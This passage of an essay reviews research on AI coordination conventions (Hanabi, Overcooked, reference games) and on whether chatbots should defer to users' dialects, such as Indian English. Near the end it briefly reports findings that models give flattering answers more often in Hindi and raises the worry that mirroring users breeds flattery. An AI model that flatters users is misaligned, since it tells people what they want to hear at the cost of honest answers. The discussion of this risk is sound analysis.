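Other-play is limited for language because it avoids codes that a stranger couldn't guess but doesn't learn the code people use. In the example with the cat and the dog, it can't do better than 50%, because A and B are interchangeable and no third option stands out. Most words are interchangeable in this sense, since nothing about the sound of "college" connects it with colleges. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also found that several incompatible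 policies may be equally good by other-play's standard, and that separate runs don't consistently choose the same one. They could fix this only with an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, which other-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What has followed since 2025

Hanabi now has a standard test of whether programs fit in with people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human players on more than 147,000 games from a website whose players share a written set of conventions. They used imitation followed by self-play with a KL penalty. Other researchers can test their programs with the stand-ins but get only 3,079 of the human games to learn from, 1,858 of them for two players. These are some of the first results for two players:

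| Method | Human data | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to imitated players | 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 1,858 games | 12.76 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | Written description | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 games | 2.12 |

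The best method, off-belief learning, used no human data. It restricts how a program interprets its partner's past moves, so that separate runs don't develop private meanings. This works in Hanabi partly because the rules give each hint a literal meaning that everyone knows, whereas a new name for a picture may have no such meaning.

The KL penalty did poorly with 1,858 games, although the same general method had produced the stand-ins when given over 50 times as many. A program trained to respond to imitated players also did better with all the data, scoring 22.59. Twenty observations had been enough in the traffic simulation because it had only two conventions to choose from. Learning a richer set of conventions evidently takes far more examples, or a better way of using them.

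Explaining the conventions in words may work better. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from early 2025, nearly doubled its score when its prompt included them, though it played only 100 games and still did badly. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had much stronger models write programs to play Hanabi, test them by self-play and revise them. When the researchers supplied the human players' basic conventions in plain English, the resulting programs outperformed existing methods when paired with a bot that the Hanabi community had built to follow those conventions. The researchers then trained a new program by self-play, penalizing it for departing from the moves that a model-written program would choose. The program trained this way did best with both that bot and Dizdarević and colleagues' stand-ins.

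The models also needed less help than earlier methods to avoid private codes. In one kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked V2, partners have to agree on a convention while they play. These are the average scores there:

| Method | With its own training partner | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

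Chirra and colleagues report that Hayler and colleagues found poor coordination even in simple tasks with older models such as GPT-5.2. Part of the improvement since then may come from letting the models test and revise their programs, which the earlier study didn't do.

None of the partners in this work were people. The Hanabi result also depends on players having written their conventions down. A hospital could similarly give a model its list of approved terms, but nobody keeps a list of the names two colleagues make up for a piece of equipment.

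### Learning to shorten from television scripts

All of these methods give a program a convention, or a way of finding one, before it interacts with a partner. A conceptual pact forms during the conversation, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people and GPT-5 mostly failed to form one together. Two teams have trained smaller models to behave more like people in such conversations.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their examples from 2,000 television scripts. A program found places where a character used a shorter phrase for something mentioned earlier. In an episode of *Frasier*, "the Seattle Christmas parade" becomes "the parade". The researchers turned these places into pairs of continuations and trained the model to prefer one continuation in each pair. In 11,106 pairs, the preferred continuation used the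 short phrase and the other repeated the long one. Another 10,135 pairs covered first mentions and favored the long phrase, because a model that says "the parade" before anyone has mentioned a parade will confuse people. The model also learned to put a special marker before anything it was mentioning again.

After training, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B played the director in a reference game that used words instead of pictures. The director had to get a matcher to choose one of four household items, such as a dustpan, without using any of the words on the cards. Each item came up six times. Gemma's messages shrank from 42.1 characters to 31.0 and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6. By the end, both models were adding less than one new word per message on average. Gemma first described a bowl by its shape, its colour and its size compared with the plates and the pot, and later called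 it just "the round thing". Without the training, the models' messages often got longer.

People still did much better. Human directors shortened their messages to 17.3 characters, with 0.38 new words per message. But this result leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, some because they misread the instructions as requiring it.

The training also worked in an ordinary task. Hua and colleagues had models complete 481 replies in conversations about official documents on subjects such as social security and motor vehicles. The trained Gemma referred to things more briefly than the original model in 121 cases and less briefly in 45, and most of the rest were ties. The training hardly changed the model's general ability.

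The evidence is limited because no person had to understand what the trained models said. In the game, the matcher was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and GPT-4o judged the replies about documents. People took part only as directors, for comparison, and in a pilot study in which human and AI matchers gave similar results.

### Rewarding success and charging for length

Vaduguru and colleagues did test their model with people in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. They trained it without examples of people shortening their descriptions. Google's Gemma 3 12B played the director in simulated reference games, describing pictures to a matcher based on the same model. Each game had four pictures, either photographs or tangrams, and each picture came up five times. At every turn the director produced four descriptions, and the matcher guessed a picture from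 each. Training then favoured the shortest description that had led to the right guess over every longer one and every one that had failed.

Descriptions get shorter because the matcher can see the earlier turns, not because this rule compares each description with the director's previous one. "The kite" may fail at first, when two pictures contain kites, and succeed later, once the matcher has seen which picture that description went with. The rule therefore selects a short description in the fourth round that it would have rejected in the first.

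Two copies of a model could easily have developed a private code in these games, but three parts of the setup discouraged it. The researchers trained only the director and kept the matcher fixed, as Lewis and colleagues had done with their second negotiator. The matcher had learned from descriptions that people had written. The training also used KL divergence to penalise the director for moving far from its starting point. This penalty uses the original model in place of the human policy *τ*, so it protects the model's existing habits, whether or not people share them.

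The trained model then directed 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams, with people as matchers:

| Change over the game | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages | −41% | −29% |
| Correct choices | about +15% | +27% |

By the last round, people also responded faster to its descriptions than to those of the models it was compared with.

Both parts of the rule were necessary. A version rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. A version rewarded only for brevity did so badly with photographs that the matcher, in this case GPT-5-mini, performed close to chance.

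This is the best evidence so far that people can use short names that a model has settled on during a conversation. But the task was easier than the one given to GPT-5, with four pictures instead of ten and the model always as the director, so the result doesn't show that training solves the problem GPT-5 failed to solve. Some people don't settle on names even with each other. Nine of the 30 human directors in the photograph games were still adding new words at the end.

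### Following a name the user chose

In both teams' games, the model chooses the name and its partner learns it. The training therefore makes a model better at establishing its own terms, which is nearly the opposite of adopting someone else's. To adopt a user's name for a tangram, such as "the dancer", the model has to use it later when it would otherwise have said something else, and neither team measured this. Hua and colleagues' scripts probably contain many cases of one character taking up another's phrase, but their tests measured how short and consistent the model's own wording was. In the test with official documents, a model could do well with a short phrase of its own, regardless of the user's wording. Vaduguru and colleagues' method could probably be adapted to teach adoption by having the partners take turns as director and ranking a description that uses the partner's name above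 an equally short one that doesn't.

A model also has to notice when a listener no longer understands a name. Hua and colleagues point out that speakers sometimes go back to a longer description when a listener seems confused, but the training pairs in their study contain no examples of this.

Remembering a name until the next session is a separate problem. In both studies, the model could settle on a consistent name only because the whole game was in the text it was reading. To use "the dancer" again next week, it would need a saved note of the name, what the name refers to, and who uses it.

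A pact holds only between the partners who made it. Neither team gave a model a new partner who was looking at the same pictures, so the experiments can't show whether it would go back to a fuller description. A model with no memory between chats won't carry one user's names over to another, but it also loses them when the same user returns. If a developer trains the model on saved chats instead, "the dancer" may turn up in conversations with people who have never heard it. To keep a name for one person only, a system would need a separate memory for each user, which neither training method provides.

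## Whether AI systems should defer to human conventions

A developer who can train a model to follow people's conventions still has to decide whether it should, and whose conventions it should follow. Deference, which means using the conventions people already have instead of the system's own, is a good default. But the case for following what a user's community expects is stronger than the case for copying how each user writes.

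### One letter, four policies

Suppose a woman in Nagpur wants her local land office to correct the spelling of her name, and asks a chatbot to improve her letter. Her draft says, "Respected sir, kindly do the needful and revert back." In Indian English, "do the needful" means "do what is necessary" and "revert back" means "reply". Four policies would give her different results:

| Policy | The letter | The chatbot's own messages to her |
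|---|---|---|
| Mirror each user | Keeps her phrases, and perhaps her slips too | Say "kindly" and "revert back", and drop articles if she does |
| Follow the user's community | Keeps what Indian officials expect, and corrects what other speakers of Indian English would call mistakes | Use ordinary written Indian English |
| Keep to one standard for everyone | "Hello, please take the necessary action and respond" | Use the same English as with everybody else |
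| Propose new conventions openly | Keeps her wording until she agrees to a change | Suggest "reply" for "revert back" and explain why |

The first two policies are forms of deference. An open proposal is compatible with either, since she can refuse it. A system that applies a single standard defers only to people who already write that way.

The reader of the letter matters as well. If she were writing to a landlord in Chicago, Indian conventions could count against her, because the landlord might not know what "the needful" is. If a chatbot can't work out who will read a letter, it can ask.

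### What models do now

Most models keep fairly close to a single standard, usually American. According to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), models write mostly American English when not told which variety of English to use. Asking for British English changes their wording to varying degrees but doesn't consistently remove the American default.

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) tested a case similar to the Nagpur letter. Five small open models rewrote 1,490 texts that contained regional expressions. "Respected sir" became "Hello", "do the needful" became "take necessary action" and "revert back" became "respond", although none of the instructions called for American or British phrasing. Telling the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the loss of these expressions by only 29%.

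Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured how far replies move towards the user's variety. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and produced versions with the same content in six other varieties, including African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They compared how many features of a variety appeared in the replies to the two versions, then divided that difference by the difference between the requests themselves. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all. Phrases copied from the request don't count. These are the scores of five deployed chatbots:

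| How the user writes | Score |
|---|---|
| African American English | at most 0.009 |
| Informal standard English | at most 0.053 |
| British spelling | 0.089 to 0.207 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.116 to 0.502 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Kou and colleagues used a slightly different formula for spelling and Pidgin. Still, the chatbots answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin and almost never used African American English. Chatbots readily repeat users' nouns but seldom adopt their grammar.

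Kou and colleagues also tested whether post-training treats varieties of English alike. For ten series of open models, they took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and measured how preference training changed the probability of each. After adjusting for each reply's length and its probability before that training, they found that the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. So a model can answer everyone in standard English and still have learned to treat their varieties differently. The difference may come from the type of feature rather than from prestige, because the favoured features were all spellings, while the others were grammar and vocabulary.

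### The case for deference

If a system doesn't follow people's conventions, the people have to adapt. Holt, Held and Yang found that speakers of South Asian English were more likely than speakers of standard American English to recall language technology failing them (*Perceptions of Language Technology Failures from South Asian English Speakers*). Speakers of African American English often had to change how they spoke for such systems, and found this frustrating and alienating, according to research by Cunningham and colleagues cited in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025). Developers can teach a model another way of writing letters once, whereas each user would have to learn a new way separately.

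Current chatbots understand almost any wording, so people mostly don't have to relearn anything to use one. But they may have to relearn conventions to meet other people's expectations. If officials get used to AI-edited letters, someone who still writes "do the needful" may look careless. This argument for deferring to human conventions is much stronger for spelling, grammar and forms of politeness than for single words, which people can easily swap.

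A second argument is that a few companies shouldn't set the norms of a language without asking its speakers. Kou and colleagues say that speakers of a language variety should decide whether a model replies in it. Chang (2026) argues in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* that communities should have authority over the design and correction of systems that use their language, rather than just supplying data or approving a finished product.

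Schools, publishers and dictionaries have always pushed people towards standards without asking them, which is an argument against demanding more of AI companies. But these institutions are numerous, differ between countries, and usually state their rules, so a writer can find a rule and argue with it. Nobody had adopted a rule in favour of "delve", so writers had none to look up. A model has to write in some variety of a language, so developers can't avoid choosing one, but they can involve the people affected instead of letting the training data set the default.

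The third argument is that people can't refuse an influence they don't notice. Hardly anyone in the "sofa" and "couch" experiment noticed the pattern in the chatbot's wording. People also pick up words from their friends without noticing, and nobody objects to that. But a person's friends influence their language in different ways, whereas a popular model pushes everyone's language in the same direction. The model's developer can also measure its influence and tell people about it.

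### The case against

Some existing conventions are unclear or leave people out. "Respected sir" assumes that the official is a man. "Revert" can also mean going back to an earlier state, so readers outside South Asia may misunderstand it. A chatbot that always deferred would keep repeating both problems. The best reply is that deference only covers what a chatbot does without asking, so it can keep "Respected sir" in the draft and still mention that the official might be a woman.

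Many users also want AI to write in the standard form. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans how AI should write in professional and personal settings. The options included always using mainstream American English, always using African American English, adapting automatically, and letting the user switch. Most participants preferred either mainstream English or the option to switch. They favoured mainstream English for completing emails but were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages.

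A chatbot should respect users' requests for mainstream English, though these requests don't prove that mainstream English is better. Sandoval and colleagues point out that people face discrimination at work and school for using African American English. Someone who expects an employer to penalise it has a good reason to ask for mainstream English, but might choose differently if the penalty disappeared.

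Mirroring can also turn into caricature. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge passages in which GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral continued real interviews and tweets in African American English. On average, the judges found the models' text about as authentic as the human text, and neither mocking nor offensive. But on a scale from −2 to 2 for sounding like mockery, they rated Llama's continuations of tweets 0.14 on average, compared with −0.79 for the human tweets. They also saw far more features of African American English in GPT-4o-mini's continuations of interviews (1.18) than in the real ones (0.18), so that model may have exaggerated the dialect. Sandoval and colleagues think the benefits outweigh these risks. However, they had given the models examples and told them to use the dialect, and a chatbot that mirrors people without being asked can go wrong in more ways.

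Kou and colleagues tried to train a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, to match its users' dialect without exaggerating it. When they rewarded it only for preferring dialect replies to standard ones, its replies to Singlish contained 2.59 times as many of the trained features as the user's message. Dialect features also appeared in replies to people who had written standard English, at about 0.57 per 100 words.

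They then added pairs that penalised exaggerated replies. This brought the Singlish replies down to 0.79 times the user's rate and almost eliminated the leak. But replies to African American English had only 0.17 times the user's rate, and the model still used some dialect after being told, "Please answer in Standard English." The method also had much less effect on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Exaggeration is therefore partly a training problem that developers can reduce, but mirroring dialects isn't yet reliable enough to be the default.

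Following the community avoids some of this. *DialectLLM* (2026) asked native speakers of six varieties, including Indian English, to compare pairs of replies written for their own dialect. They preferred replies that left out the colloquial features typical of users. One person commented on the Scottish replies that a model shouldn't copy "ye" or "youse". So people can find a form natural from a user but wrong from an assistant. Standard English wasn't one of the choices, so the comparison doesn't show that they would prefer dialect to it.

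A related worry is that a chatbot that talks like its users will also tell them what they want to hear. The evidence for this is weak. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026), four open models gave flattering answers 12 to 16 percentage points more often in Hindi than in English, but the study used only 50 prompts per model and didn't test the effect of mirroring a user's style. In principle, developers can make a chatbot that adopts its users' conventions without flattering them. For example, it could use "Respected sir" in a letter without agreeing that the land office made a mistake.

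Finally, deference can keep a poor convention in place. As the earlier payoff calculation showed, a chatbot that mirrors its users makes an established word harder to displace, mainly when mismatches carry a large penalty. In those cases, this is a good reason to let chatbots propose changes openly. In other cases, a deferential chatbot would follow its users once they switched to a new word.

### Whose convention counts

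Indian English has its own norms, so "do the needful" is not a learner's mistake. According to *Anuvani-LID* (2026), the linguist Kachru called Indian English "an Indian language in its own right", and 128.5 million Indians speak English, nearly all as a second or third language. But Indian English also varies. The 117 speakers in one collection of recordings had 19 first languages between them. A developer who chose a single Indian standard could suppress that variation, much as the American default suppresses Indian English.

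For minority languages, the choice of policy may affect whether people keep using the language. Chang discusses Hakka, which many families in Taiwan have stopped passing on. Research on three national surveys between 2004 and 2016 linked the loss to television, migration out of Hakka areas and parents marrying outside the group. Chang suggests that AI could add to this loss in two opposite ways. If chatbots work badly in Hakka, people may switch to Mandarin because it is easier, even though they still value Hakka. If chatbots work well in only one variety of Hakka, people may keep the language but lose some of its local vocabulary and ways of being polite.

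A developer who fixes the first problem can therefore make the second worse. Chang proposes "mainstreaming without homogenization", which means making a language usable for more tasks while keeping its legitimate alternatives available. Chang accepts standardisation in general, since shared forms help with teaching and communication, but objects to systems that remove alternatives without being asked and present the result as a neutral improvement.

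This is a sensible distinction, and it applies equally to the Nagpur letter. But Chang's paper is conceptual and contains no measurements of how chatbots affect Hakka. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike, but English in India is in a much stronger position than Hakka in Taiwan.

Giving the community authority also raises the question of who speaks for it. Chang acknowledges that speakers disagree about vocabulary, spelling and regional usage, and that a consultation may favour recognised experts, dominant varieties or people with better access to technology. Surveys like Sandoval and colleagues' reach more ordinary speakers, but following the majority would still impose its preference on everyone else. Community preferences are therefore better suited to setting a default than to deciding which conventions an AI system uses with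 each member.

A developer also can't simply look up a community's conventions. Chang cites experiments by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues in which access to search results improved models' scores on cultural facts but didn't make their answers seem more familiar with the culture, and could make them more stereotyped. Learning from members' own conversations might work better, but Chang argues that people don't consent to having their conversations collected and reused just by using a service. If they did, developers could justify taking more of a community's data as a way of deferring to it.

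### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, combines several of these policies. By default, the models should write in the tone of a colleague, with correct spelling, grammar and punctuation. This rule doesn't specify whose grammar counts as correct, so it doesn't settle how models should treat "revert back".

OpenAI lets users change a model's tone without asking, so someone who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting in return. But a voice model must not change how it speaks during a conversation, including its accent, unless the user explicitly requests it. If a user asking about Mount Everest requests a Nepalese accent, the model should change only its accent, without adding stereotypes such as "my friend" or a remark about brave sherpas.

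OpenAI also tells its models to avoid clichéd phrases for the sake of clarity, but the rule doesn't address what happens when millions of people read the same phrases. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises people transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. That promise could cover a model's favoured wording, if OpenAI considers wording important enough.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce updates to these rules in December 2025 and August 2026, but neither announcement mentions dialect. According to the notes, ChatGPT users can choose a base style and adjust features such as warmth and emoji use. These settings give them some control over tone but don't let them choose between Indian and American English. OpenAI has also disclosed changes in wording in the notes, telling users in March 2026, for example, that it had reduced teasers like "You'll never believe…".

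Other AI companies, including Anthropic, publish their own documents on how their models should behave, so OpenAI's rules don't represent the whole industry's position. OpenAI's rules also describe how it intends its models to behave, and it says the models don't yet fully follow them.

### When each policy is defensible

Mirroring is easiest to defend for wording that stays between the user and the chatbot. If someone calls a spreadsheet "the monster", the chatbot can do the same, because this affects nobody else and the chatbot can drop the name as soon as the user does. With a stigmatised dialect, the chatbot should wait for an invitation before using it and stop when asked. Kou and colleagues' trained model didn't reliably stop when asked.

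Following a community's conventions is a better default for text that its members will read. This requires some evidence of what they expect, preferably from asking them, and an easy way for each writer to choose something else. The woman in Nagpur, for example, may well know that the official in her land office prefers plain English.

A single standard is reasonable when the user asks for one or when a shared form is needed, for example to let a hospital's computers find every record of a condition. The chatbot should then say which standard it has applied. A user who knows that her letter was put into American business English can object to the change. If the chatbot says only that it has improved the letter, she may conclude that her own English was wrong.

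Open proposals make sense when there is no convention yet or the existing one causes trouble. The chatbot should show the old wording beside the new and let the user keep either. But individual consent isn't enough to protect a language, because people tend to accept defaults, as the programmers on Kaggle did with the number 42. If every writer in India freely accepted "reply", "revert" could disappear without anyone deciding that it should.

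Developers could reduce this risk by varying their models' suggestions between equally good alternatives, and by publishing which changes the models suggest most and how often people accept them. They would also need to watch for effects early, because withdrawing a suggestion after a month might undo most of its effect, but would change very little once officials expect the new wording and offices have printed it on their forms.
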